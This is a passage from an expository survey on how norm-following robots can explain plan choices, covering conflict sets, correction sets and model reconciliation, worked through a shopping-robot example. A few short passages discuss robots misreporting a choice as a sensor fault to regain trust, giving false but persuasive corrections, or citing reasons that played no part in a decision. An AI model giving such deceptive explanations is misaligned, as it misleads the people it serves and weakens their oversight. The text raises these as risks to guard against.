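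Plausibility also seems to matter, at least in related research. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, studies why people suspect hidden risks or bad intentions when a robot makes an overly generous offer, such as a cookie with two dollars. In earlier experiments, the robot explained that it had already eaten cookies with friends, which is hard to believe of a robot. As the title indicates, plausible explanations reduce the suspicion. No one breaks a norm in this scenario, but it suggests that a robot should not give human reasons that could not apply to it, such as having felt guilty about stealing.

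### Whether justifications lower blame too easily

If justifications reduce blame, they may do so whether or not the robot deserves less blame, because listeners hear the robot's words but do not see its computation. The robot in the shop with locked cases could claim to have resisted theft and get the same credit as a robot that had the opportunity to steal. A company whose robots cause harm would have an incentive to supply them with respectable reasons.

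People do not seem to accept just any reason, though. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* tested robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways, as serving themselves, serving others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. When people saw the robot on video, its explanation did not significantly affect how moral they judged it to be or how much they trusted it. The effects were still small when the robot was in the room. In one exception, which supports the objection, people held the robot less responsible for behaviour concerning liberty or oppression if it said it was doing what was normal.

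Lower blame is sometimes correct. An owner who assumes the robot forgot the watch will blame it for carelessness. After learning that the robot could have brought both items home only by stealing one, the owner has good reason to blame it less. But the justification must be true, meaning that the norm affected the choice and the facts behind it are right. A robot whose card reader failed should therefore report the fault and not cite the norm against stealing. For the robot facing locked cases, tests of the planner can show that the reason it gave played no part in its choice.

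Even a true justification can draw attention away from the people responsible for the priorities. "I put not stealing first" sounds like the robot's own decision, although a designer set that priority. If the robot instead says "My manufacturer ranked theft as the worst violation," a dissatisfied listener knows where to complain.

The objection does show that reduced blame is a poor measure of whether an explanation is good. Restored trust is also a poor measure. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, admitting an error repaired more trust than admitting a choice, so a designer who tuned a robot's explanations only for trust would have a reason to make it report choices as sensor faults.

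## Showing that no plan satisfies every norm

An owner who thinks 80 euros would cover both the glasses and the watch will assume the missing watch is a mistake. To answer, the robot has to show that no plan would have kept all three of its norms. The software must therefore rule out every plan, whereas it would need only one plan to show that the norms are compatible. Planners are usually better at finding plans than at proving that none exists, as Welt, Lodemann and colleagues point out in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*. If a planner gives up after a minute, it is still unknown whether the norms are compatible.

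ShopWorld is small enough to search completely, so a planner can find the plan with the lowest violation cost. The norms are compatible if and only if that cost is zero. The same test works for any subset of the norms when only violations of those norms count towards the cost. It would be better for the robot to name the norms that clash, because "I checked, and it was impossible" would not help the owner much, particularly if the robot had twenty norms and only three of them clashed.

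### Conflict sets and correction sets

A minimal conflict set is a set of norms that no plan can satisfy together, but that becomes satisfiable if any one of them is dropped. The shopping robot has exactly one, {T, G, W}. The two items cost 110 euros together, and the robot has only 80. If it drops W, it can buy the glasses; if it drops G, it can buy the watch; and if it drops T, it can steal.

A minimal correction set is a set of norms whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, with no norm removed needlessly. The three here are {T}, {G} and {W}, but minimal correction sets can differ in size. If the robot had only 40 euros and could afford neither item, T would conflict with G and, separately, with W. The minimal correction sets would then be {T}, which allows the robot to steal both items, and {G, W}, which means it goes home with nothing. Given its priorities, the robot would choose {G,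 W}, even though this gives up more norms.

Fouilhé and colleagues define both kinds of set in the same way for a user's goals. Conflict sets explain why some goals are impossible together, and correction sets show how to make them possible. In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Shopping is possible in any case, but cooking and the match both fall in the evening. The paper prints the conflict as two sets, one containing only cooking and the other only the match. This must be a misprint, since it would mean the parent could do neither. By the paper's definition, the only conflict set contains both cooking and the match, and dropping either activity is a correction.

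Every correction set must include at least one norm from every conflict set. Otherwise, all the norms in some conflict set would still be in force, and no plan could satisfy them all.

Conversely, removing at least one norm from every conflict set leaves norms that can all be satisfied together. If the remaining norms were still incompatible, one could keep discarding norms until removing any other would make the rest satisfiable. The norms left would then form a conflict set from which nothing had been removed, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call a set that overlaps every set in a collection a hitting set, so the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Likewise, the conflict sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. Welt and colleagues trace this duality to Reiter's work on diagnosis.

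### A fourth norm

The duality is trivial with only three norms, so suppose the owner is in a hurry and adds a norm D, "leave within two actions", with priority 0 and weight 1. Picking up an item, buying it and leaving each take one action. An honest purchase or stealing both items then takes three actions, while stealing one item takes two.

No plan satisfies any three of the four norms:

- {T, G, W} fails because the robot has too little money, as before.
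- {T, G, D} fails because buying the glasses takes three actions.
- {T, W, D} fails because buying the watch takes three actions too.
- {G, W, D} fails because even a thief needs three actions to leave with both items.

Any two of the norms are compatible but any three conflict, so all four triples are minimal conflict sets. Resolving the conflict now requires removing two norms, and any two will do, so all six pairs are minimal correction sets. The table gives the optimal plan for each removed pair.

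| Norms given up | Cheapest plan | Cost at priority 1 | Cost at priority 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and W | Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| G and D | Buy the watch | 0 | 2 |
| W and D | Buy the glasses | 0 | 2 |
| T and G | Take the watch unpaid | 1 | 1 |
| T and W | Take the glasses unpaid | 1 | 1 |
| T and D | Buy one item, take the other unpaid | 1 | 1 |

T's priority rules out the three pairs that contain it, even though their plans have a lower total violation weight at priority 0. The other three pairs tie at a total of 2, so adding D has made walking straight out of the shop as good as buying something, which the owner may not have intended. Giving D a weight of 0.5 would fix this by reducing the total for either purchase to 1.5.

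If a planner only records whether each norm was broken, the norms that its best plan breaks always form a minimal correction set, since breaking any more would add to the penalty for no benefit. This can fail when the planner counts violations, as it does for T, because breaking one norm twice may carry a larger penalty than breaking two norms once each.

### Finding one conflict set

The simplest way to find a conflict set is to delete norms one at a time. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, use this method on instructions for robots:

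1. Start with all the norms, having checked that they are incompatible.
2. Remove one norm and test whether any plan satisfies the rest.
3. If no plan does, leave the norm out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every norm has had one turn.

One pass through the norms is enough. The procedure restores a norm only if a plan could satisfy the remaining norms without it, and deleting more norms later cannot change that. Four norms therefore need four tests after the initial check.

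Suppose the shopping robot removes T first. The remaining norms, {G, W, D}, are still incompatible, so T stays out. Removing any one of these leaves a compatible pair, so each goes back, and the result is {G, W, D}. If the robot removes D first instead, the result is {T, G, W}. In the first case it would tell its owner, "Nobody could bring out both items in two actions." In the second it would say, "I couldn't afford both." Both statements are true, but the order of the tests determines which one the owner hears. Norms tested late are more likely to end up in the conflict set, so the software should leave any norm the user asked about until last.

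*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented one of the first systems to give this sort of feedback to people who instruct a robot in ordinary English. The software translates the instructions into temporal logic and looks for a controller guaranteed to carry them out. If there is none, it briefly explains why. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) extended the system. In one example, the instructions are "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera". The software's explanation quotes the two kitchen instructions and leaves out the camera. It can do this because it records which sentence produced each formula. Without that record, the user would get the conflict set as a list of logical formulas.

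### Finding all of them

A single conflict set can give the owner false hope. An owner who hears only "I couldn't afford both" may send 30 euros more next time and find that D is still an obstacle. The software needs every conflict set to prevent this.

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) gives two ways of finding every minimal conflict set, meaning a set of goals that is unachievable but becomes achievable whichever goal is removed. The first starts with all the goals and removes them one at a time, calling a planner on each set it reaches. The second starts with no goals and adds them until the set becomes unachievable. Removing goals is faster when most of them are compatible, and adding them is faster when few are. In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals for both methods.

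No algorithm can avoid this entirely, because the list may be exponentially long. If a robot with twenty norms could satisfy any nine but never ten, it would have 184,756 minimal conflict sets. Real problems are usually less extreme, but there are soon too many sets to include in an explanation. The main planning task in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues had 19 goals, 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets.

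These searches repeat much of their work, since every planner call explores the same world. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this by exploring the world once and recording the largest sets of goals that any plan achieves. A set of goals is achievable exactly when one of the recorded sets contains it, so no further planning is necessary. In a comparison on 1,517 benchmark problems, with the cost limit at three quarters of the best known plan's cost, the earlier methods found all the conflict sets in 522 problems and the best new method did so in 745. The new method also accepts goals written in finite-trace LTL, the version of linear temporal logic for sequences that end.

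Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, built the first program that lists every minimal conflict set among finite-trace LTL formulas. It searches for sequences of events up to some length that satisfy the formulas. If it finds none, it checks whether a longer sequence would work before reporting a conflict. This check matters for robots too, because a planner limited to plans of up to three actions would wrongly report that nobody can buy both items, however much money they have, when buying both takes five actions.

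The test collection contained 2,079 contradictory problems, and the program had five minutes for each. It listed every conflict set for 1,273 of them. In one group of 500 random problems, it finished only 134, and had found almost 1.3 million conflict sets in the others when time ran out. However, checking whether the formulas are compatible and finding a single conflict set both need only polynomial memory, so a robot that cannot list every conflict set may still be able to report one.

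Even a complete list of conflict sets needs filtering before anyone reads it. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, describe a delivery problem with two trucks, eleven requirements and ten conflict sets. If adding a requirement makes the problem unsolvable, they suggest reporting only the conflict sets that include that requirement. If an owner has just added D, this would leave out {T, G, W}, which was already a conflict set.

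For a question such as "Why didn't you bring the watch?", Fouilhé and colleagues keep a conflict set only if the current plan satisfies every goal in it that the user didn't ask about. If the robot with four norms has bought the glasses, its plan satisfies T and G, and only {T, G, W} of its four conflict sets passes the filter. Removing W leaves T and G, so the robot can answer that it could not have brought the watch without either stealing or giving up the glasses. It doesn't need to mention D, which its plan had already broken.

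### Contradictions in logic and conflicts in the world

The program by Ielo and colleagues would find no conflict if it were given only the formulas for T, G and W, because the conflict comes from the prices and the budget.

Other norms contradict each other whatever the world is like. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, give an example in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic to measured quantities and time limits. An irrigation system has three requirements:

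- At every moment, the flow must reach at least 50 litres per minute at some point between 10 and 40 time units later.
- Whenever the flow reaches that level, it must fall below 5 within 10 units and stay there for another 30.
- The flow must always stay below 100.

The software finds in less than a second that the requirements are incompatible, and it identifies the first two as the conflict set. The compulsory dry spell lasts 30 units, so it can fill the whole period in which the system must water again. Someone has to rewrite one of the requirements, because a bigger pump would not help.

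When norms conflict only because of the robot's circumstances, changing those circumstances is also an option. In an example from Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. With 16 units, it can deliver all three. Software can distinguish this kind of conflict from a contradiction between the norms themselves by running the test twice, once on the norms alone and once with the model of the world included. If the norms are incompatible even without the model, they contradict each other.

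It can be hard to tell from the norms alone whether they contradict each other or conflict only because of the robot's surroundings. Lignos and colleagues describe a hospital robot with orders to keep its camera on at all times, never to use it in restricted areas, to avoid the lounge and to start in the central hallway. Every room is restricted except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The two camera orders look contradictory, but a robot that started in the closet could obey both by staying there with its camera on. From the hallway, the only unrestricted room it can reach in time is the lounge, which it has been told to avoid. All four orders therefore belong to the conflict set, and the explanation makes sense only to someone who knows the map.

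Some conflicts depend on what other people do. If a user tells the robot "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", it can obey both until the user walks into the kitchen. Lignos and colleagues call such instructions unrealizable, and call instructions that fail whatever happens unsatisfiable. They explain unrealizable instructions with a game in which the user plays the robot and the software controls the surroundings. When the user tries to follow the person being followed into the kitchen, the software shows which instruction forbids the move. Saying "No plan could satisfy these norms" would be misleading, because the robot would have succeeded if the user had stayed out of the kitchen.

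A norm may also be impossible to satisfy by itself, in which case it forms a conflict set of one. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) describes a robot that has two seconds to reach a region 5 metres away along one axis and 7 along the other. The requirement is consistent, but the robot's limits on speed and acceleration let it cover at most 3.5 metres along each axis in that time.

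All of these verdicts depend on the solver being correct. Two of the *STLSAT* researchers had helped develop an earlier method that skipped stretches of time to reduce computation. They later found that it could skip the moment when two requirements conflicted, so it sometimes classified incompatible requirements as compatible. A robot relying on that method might tell its owner that a fully compliant plan existed when none did.

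### The facts behind a conflict

The owner can see from the set {T, G, W} which norms conflict, but not that the cause is money. In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann raise this objection to conflict sets in general and propose explaining a conflict by the smallest change in resources or time limits that would remove it. In their example, a Mars rover cannot upload two of its samples because the upload period is too short. The explanation is that the period would have to start three time units earlier or end one unit later.

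To compute such explanations, the software needs a list of possible changes, ordered from stricter to looser. It finds the conflicts under each change and records where each conflict first disappears. Any plan that works with less fuel or time also works with more, so the software can reuse results from the stricter versions and skip much of the search.

For the shopping robot with its original three norms, the smallest sufficient budget increase is 30 euros. With D added, 30 more euros would still remove the conflict set {T, G, W}, and allowing one more action would remove the other three. Making both changes would give the robot 110 euros and a limit of three actions, but buying both items takes five actions, so the four norms together would form a new conflict set. The robot should therefore test a combination of changes before suggesting it.

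The list of possible changes also limits what the robot can name as the cause. The conflict would disappear if the watch cost 20 euros instead of 50, but if the software can vary only the budget, the robot's explanation will never include the price. This hardly matters to an owner, who controls the budget and not the price, though a shopkeeper might want the explanation based on price.

Welt and colleagues look for the cause by removing facts from the model instead of changing amounts. Their method finds the smallest correction, meaning the smallest set of state variables that the planner must ignore for the problem to become solvable. It never removes the goals. If the shopping model tracked the robot's money as a variable, ignoring it would let the robot buy both items, which identifies money as the obstacle. The search uses the duality between corrections and conflicts, which are sets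 of variables that together make the problem unsolvable. It proposes a smallest set that includes at least one variable from every conflict found so far, then tests whether ignoring that set makes the problem solvable. If not, it adds another conflict and tries again. For medium-sized and large corrections, this was consistently faster than trying every set in order of size. Deciding whether a correction of a given size exists is PSPACE-complete, as is planning itself.

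Another approach is to leave out details that don't affect the conflict. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* uses simplified versions of a planning problem to explain briefly why it has no solution. If a version with fewer restrictions is already unsolvable, the restrictions it leaves out are not needed to explain the failure. In the shop, a version with only the prices, the budget and the three norms would be enough, and the robot could skip the details of picking things up.

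A change that is certain to work may be much larger than necessary. Malik's slow robot needs at least 1.75 more seconds to reach its region. His method finds a workable extension in under a millisecond, but the extension is 14.6 seconds because the calculation includes generous safety margins. An older method, which he reimplemented for comparison, took about a second and proposed a shorter delay, but it also reduced the time the robot had to stay in the region from 8 seconds to 6.2. Malik's answer is a reasonable basis for a new plan, but "I needed 14.6 more seconds" would be a false explanation. The robot should say that 14.6 more seconds would have been enough.

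### Why the robot chose one correction

A conflict set does not rank its norms. An owner who saw only {T, G, W} could not tell that the robot would sooner violate W than T, and might wonder why it did not steal.

Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, face the same problem in driving. A car may have to make way for an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep its distance from obstacles, all in a narrow lane that is partly blocked. A controller that treats every rule as absolute finds no solution and may simply stop, which can leave the car blocking the ambulance. Wu and Lyu divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. Their controller keeps every non-negotiable rule and allows each negotiable rule φ to fall short by some amount δ_φ ≥ 0. It then minimises

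Σ δ_φ, summed over the negotiable rules.

A minimum of zero means the norms are compatible. This method can allow a small violation of a norm, so the car might cross the line by only half a metre, whereas a correction set drops the norm completely.

The division into negotiable and non-negotiable rules explains why the car gave up one kind of rule and not another, but not how it chose among the negotiable ones. Wu and Lyu note that several solutions can usually reach the same minimum shortfall while distributing it differently and producing different manoeuvres. "I broke the rules as little as possible" would then be true of each solution, so it would not explain why the car crossed the line when it could have passed closer to an obstacle.

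The shopping robot with three norms has the same difficulty. Its priorities rule out {T}, but {G} and {W} both have a penalty of 1. To explain the missing watch, the robot has to add to the conflict set the facts that T outranks W and that giving up the glasses would have been just as good.

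## Correcting a user who believes a violation-free plan exists

An owner who has the facts wrong will not accept that T, G and W conflict. Suppose the owner knows that the glasses cost 60 euros, but believes the robot had 120 euros, the watch costs 15 euros and the shop has one exit. The two items would then cost 75 euros together, so the robot could have bought both without breaking any norm. In fact, the robot had 80 euros, the watch costs 50 euros and the shop has two exits.

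Model reconciliation looks for the fewest corrections to the user's beliefs that would make the robot's plan look right to them. Listing every fact the planner used would mostly repeat what the user already knows. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They objected that earlier planners explained plans purely in terms of their own models, a "soliloquy" that helps only people who already know those models well.

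### The robot's model and the user's model

The robot's planner used a model containing the starting situation, the goals, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. The software also needs a model of what the user believes about the same things. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), which sets out the mature theory, defines this second model as the robot's estimate of the model that the user thinks the robot is using.

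A plan needs explaining when it is the best plan in the robot's model but not in the user's. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. If M_H is the estimated user model and M_H + E is that model after a set of corrections E, then E explains π when

C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E).

In the 2017 version, the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. Sreedharan and colleagues note that other measures of preference would work too, so a robot with norms can use violation cost instead. The equation allows ties, so buying the glasses satisfies it even though buying the watch would have been just as good.

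If the user names a foil, the 2021 version requires only that the robot's plan work in the corrected model and have a lower cost there than the foil. The robot may then need fewer corrections, because it no longer has to defend its plan against every alternative. But when the foil is buying the watch, the two purchases have equal violation costs, so no true correction can meet the condition, and the robot should say that they tied.

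### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it satisfies the equation. A list of every difference between the models is always complete, but it may be long, and the owner would have to hear about the exits. A list of only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan is shorter but may not be complete. In the shop, it would leave out the price of the watch, because the robot never bought the watch. A minimally complete explanation, or minimal explanation, is a complete one with the fewest corrections.

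Even a complete explanation can fail later if the user learns another true fact. The paper's example is Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucked its arm before carrying a block across the room. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

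Suppose the user then finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. Not knowing that tucking the arm lowers it, the user thinks the robot skipped a step, and the plan looks wrong again. A monotonic explanation is a complete one that no further true correction can undo. The shortest one for Fetch is that moving requires a lowered torso and tucking the arm lowers it. This doesn't include the original correction, so a robot can't always build the shortest monotonic explanation by adding to the minimal one.

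### Searching for the corrections

To find a minimal explanation, the software starts from the user's model and changes it towards the robot's, one fact at a time. It tries single corrections first, then pairs and so on, and stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is best. For the shopping robot, the four combinations of the two money facts are:

| Corrections | Budget | Price of both items | Can the robot buy both? |
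|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 75 | Yes |
| Budget only | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| Watch price only | 120 | 110 | Yes |
| Budget and watch price | 80 | 110 | No |

Correcting the number of exits changes none of these answers. The search therefore rejects the original model and all three single corrections, then accepts correcting the budget and the price together. The robot can say, "I had 80 euros, not 120, and the watch costs 50, not 15." If it corrected only one of these beliefs, the owner could still point to a way to afford both items.

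The search for a monotonic explanation works in reverse, starting from the robot's model and finding the largest set of facts that the user can keep getting wrong. Restoring the owner's false belief about the exits doesn't make a violation-free plan seem possible. Restoring either the false budget or the false price makes both items seem affordable again, so the software can skip every larger set that includes one of them. Only the belief about the exits can stay uncorrected, so the minimal explanation is also monotonic here.

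This would change if the shop gave members 35 euros off and the owner, who had never heard of the discount, wrongly assumed that the robot was a member. The same two corrections would satisfy the owner at first. After hearing about the discount, the owner would calculate that both items cost 75 euros and object again. A monotonic explanation would also mention that the robot is not a member.

Minimal explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In four test problems about a planetary rover, Chakraborti and colleagues created nine or ten relevant differences between the models, and one or two corrections were enough to explain the plan. But *n* differences give 2ⁿ possible combinations of corrections, and testing each one requires solving a planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.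 A quicker version replaces the test for the best plan with simpler checks, such as whether the plan the user expected still works. In two logistics problems, it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

Faster computers will help only up to a point. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that deciding whether a short enough explanation exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP. Roughly, the software must find a set of corrections and show that no other plan is better once the user accepts them.

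There may also be several minimal explanations. If the owner knew the budget but thought the glasses cost 35 euros and the watch 40, correcting either price would be enough. Sreedharan and colleagues report that people sometimes respond differently to equivalent explanations, and that in one study they preferred explanations about the effects of actions. A designer can weight the search to favor preferred corrections.

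### The same problem in logic

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) replaces the two planning models with two sets of logical statements, one for the robot and one for the user. A statement φ follows from the robot's set but not from the user's. The task is to find the smallest set of the robot's statements that makes φ follow when added to the user's set. In the shop, φ would be "no plan satisfies T, G and W".

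Their algorithm first removes beliefs of the user that contradict the robot's, then uses the duality between conflict sets and correction sets to avoid trying every combination. For the shopping robot, it might go as follows:

1. Propose an empty explanation. φ doesn't follow, because the robot might have had enough money.
2. Find a set of facts from which every explanation must include at least one. Here this could be the budget alone.
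3. Propose the budget. φ still doesn't follow, because the watch might be cheap, so every explanation must also include its price.
4. Propose the budget and the price. φ follows, and the search ends.

In tests on 12 planning problems, Vasileiou and colleagues removed several conditions and effects from every action in the user's model. The 2017 search finished none of the 12 within 25 minutes, while the new algorithm solved most of them in under five seconds. But when each action lacked only one condition and one effect, the new algorithm took 125 seconds on one block-stacking problem that the 2017 search solved in 9.5.

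Classical planning uses facts that are either true or false, so it handles quantities such as money or fuel awkwardly. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, extended the approach to hybrid problems, which include continuously changing quantities. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that no algorithm can always find the best plan for such systems, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans. To correct an owner who insists that the robot could have followed every norm, an explanation only needs to show that it could not, which is a separate task from showing that the robot's plan was the best of the remaining ones.

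### When the user suggests a plan

An owner may suggest a way around the problem, such as "Buy the watch first, then use what's left for the glasses." *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) describes software that explains why such advice fails. The software turns the advice into a constraint on plans, which can be a formula in linear temporal logic, and looks for the step at which every plan that follows the advice gets stuck.

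The software does this with models that leave out some facts. If a model of the shop ignores money, the owner's suggestion works, and any plan that follows it must reach certain subgoals in order: own the watch, own the glasses, leave with both. The software then restores facts until the suggestion becomes impossible to follow, and reports the first subgoal that the robot can no longer reach. After paying 50 euros for the watch, the robot would have 30 left, so it could not buy the glasses. This explanation is easier to follow than being told only that no plan exists, because it starts from the owner's idea.

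The method assumes only that the user's model is one of the simplified versions. It doesn't need the user's exact model, because an explanation that works for a simpler version also works for a more detailed one. The assumption fits users who are missing facts better than users who believe false ones. For example, an owner who has never thought about money fits it, but one who is sure the watch costs 15 euros does not.

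Sreedharan and colleagues tested the format on people recruited online, who read a conversation about a delivery plan and chose the explanation they preferred. Of 39 valid responses, 95% favoured a concise explanation over a list of three failed plans. In a second test with about 60 valid responses, 75% wanted to hear about the unreachable subgoal, and 44% wanted a failed example plan as well. The tests measured only preference, so they don't show which explanation people understood best.

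### How people give and use corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments on model reconciliation, published under the same main title as the 2017 paper. Both involved a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. The robot had an accurate map, but its human commander had an old one that did not show which paths rubble had blocked and which had opened up.

In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers told 12 students to make sure the commander would see that the route was correct and the best available. Most of this group's explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten students also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations. People can evidently produce minimal explanations, but these students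 didn't unless told to. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so listing everything took little effort.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. They saw 12 routes on an outdated map and judged whether each was the best or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Participants lost 5 points if they asked for an explanation, which came as corrections to the map, and none if they passed. To discourage guessing, the researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible.

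Participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", according to Chakraborti and colleagues. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. So people can use corrections to judge a plan, at least when they can see the corrections on a map. The experiment didn't measure how much the corrections helped, because no comparison group judged the same routes without them. It also didn't involve norms, and an owner has more reason to resent a missing watch than a commander has to resent a detour.

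The theory was worse at predicting when people would want an explanation. Participants asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map. When their map had a better route, about 40% of the time they did not ask. The theory assumes that users can work out the best plan in their own model, which these participants apparently could not always do. Checking a plan against twenty norms would be much harder for an owner than adding up two prices.

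Some students in the first experiment left out facts that the commander could infer from the robot's earlier actions, such as that a corridor was clear because the robot had driven down it. The shopping robot could also leave out a correction that its owner can infer. If the owner sees that 20 euros remain after a 60-euro purchase, they can work out that the budget was 80, so the robot only needs to tell them the price of the watch.

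A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. In the experiments in Chakraborti and colleagues' 2018 preprint, the robot's best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that were best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16. The shopping robot did not have this option because its owner expected it to buy two items it could not afford.

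### When the robot misjudges the user's beliefs

The correction depends on the robot's estimate of what the user believes. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner knows the price of the watch, it will correct only the budget. The owner will then compare 75 euros with 80 and conclude that the robot could have bought both. The opposite mistake is less serious, since the owner only hears a price they already knew.

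Sreedharan and colleagues handle this uncertainty by marking some of the user's beliefs as merely possible. A conformant explanation works whichever of these beliefs the user holds. If the robot isn't sure whether the owner knows the price, it mentions both the budget and the price. To avoid saying more than necessary, it can use a conditional explanation, which begins with a question such as "Did you know that the watch costs 50 euros?" If the owner says yes, the robot only has to correct the budget.

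With *k* uncertain beliefs there are up to 2ᵏ possible user models, but the software needs to check the robot's plan against only two. The plan must be the best one in the most permissive model, where every uncertain belief makes success easier, and it must work in the most restrictive model. In the shop, the most permissive model has the largest budget and the lowest prices the owner might believe in. If the robot can't afford both items in that model, it can't afford them in any other. In a test with 16 possible models, this approach took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for handling the models one at a time.

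Another option is to attach probabilities to the user's beliefs, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) does with the logical version. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) does without an explicit user model. It argues that users of assistive robots can't realistically be expected to supply their whole mental model, and has the robot and user find their differences through dialogue. This seems a better fit for a household robot, whose owner will rarely have told it what they think things cost.

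### When the user is right

Model reconciliation always moves the user's model towards the robot's. Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that only the user's model can contain errors. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model may be wrong, but a robot can explain its plan only in terms of what it believes.

If the card reader is faulty, as in the earlier example, the owner is wrong about the watch but right about the 120 euros. The search would still produce both corrections, but the one about the 120 euros would be false. An owner who trusted the robot might accept it and never discover the fault.

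The robot can reduce this risk by saying where each correction comes from. If it says "My card reader showed 80 euros" rather than "You gave me 80 euros", the owner can check the bank statement without being told they made a mistake. The robot should also consider who is more likely to be right. It has just seen the price tag, so it can correct the owner about the price with some confidence. But the owner loaded the card and probably knows how much was on it, so the robot would do better to ask about the budget before correcting it. If the owner is right, the robot should update its model and plan again.

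The 2017 search does guard against deliberate falsehood, since it makes only changes that agree with the robot's model. Without this restriction, a robot could choose whichever false corrections were most persuasive, a possibility that Chakraborti and Kambhampati explore in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*

### When the user ranks the norms differently

Suppose the owner knows the budget and both prices, but needs the watch more than the glasses and would give W a weight of 2. By the owner's ranking, buying the watch has a violation cost of 1 and buying the glasses has a violation cost of 2, so no fact about the shop will make the glasses the better purchase.

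Krarup and colleagues observe that model reconciliation could still apply if preferences counted as part of the model. This works if the owner thinks the robot also gave W a weight of 2. The robot can correct this false belief by saying that it gave the two items equal weight. The owner will then understand the choice, even if they still dislike it.

But if the owner already knows the robot's weights and thinks they are wrong, there is nothing to correct. The user model represents what the owner thinks the robot used, so it already matches the robot's model. The search would return an empty explanation, even though the owner still has a reasonable complaint. Software could produce a "correction" by putting the owner's own weights into the user model and replacing them with the robot's, but that would treat a disagreement about what matters as a factual mistake. The robot should instead say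 that it gave the watch and the glasses equal weight, and let the owner dispute that.

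## Comparing the chosen plan with the best alternative

An owner may accept that 80 euros could not cover both items and that theft is the most serious violation, yet still suspect that the robot overlooked a better plan. The robot can respond by comparing its plan with an alternative, but a poor alternative proves little. Buying the glasses is better than stealing both items, but so is going home with nothing. A fair comparison uses the best plan that fits the owner's question. If that plan is no better than the robot's, no other plan that fits the question is better either.

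### Replanning with the question as a norm

The 2020 algorithm by Kasenberg and colleagues finds this alternative by running the robot's own planner again. As in the 2019 system, a question takes the form "why φ?" in temporal logic, so "Why did you buy the glasses?" becomes "why ◇ bought(glasses)?" The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Check whether φ is true of the actual trajectory. If it is false, stop and report that.
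2. Run the planner with "not φ" as its only norm. If no trajectory satisfies it, stop and report that φ could not have been false.
3. Add "not φ" to the robot's usual norms, with a priority one above the highest, and run the planner again.
4. Compare the resulting trajectory with the actual one on the usual norms alone.

In step 3, "not φ" gets priority 2 because T has priority 1 in the shop. This priority makes the planner prefer any trajectory that avoids φ to any that doesn't, and step 2 has shown that at least one trajectory avoids φ. Among the trajectories that avoid φ, the planner picks the one that ranks best on the usual norms. The extra norm is only for this search, and step 4 has to leave it out because the actual trajectory always breaks it.

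The algorithm also handles factual questions of the form "did φ happen?", so there are four types of answer:

| Answer | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Factual question, φ true | "Did you buy the glasses?" |
| The statement is false | Either kind of question, φ false | "Why didn't you buy anything?" |
| The opposite was impossible | Why-question, φ true on every trajectory | "Why didn't you buy everything?" |
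| There was an alternative | Why-question, φ avoidable | "Why did you buy the glasses?" |

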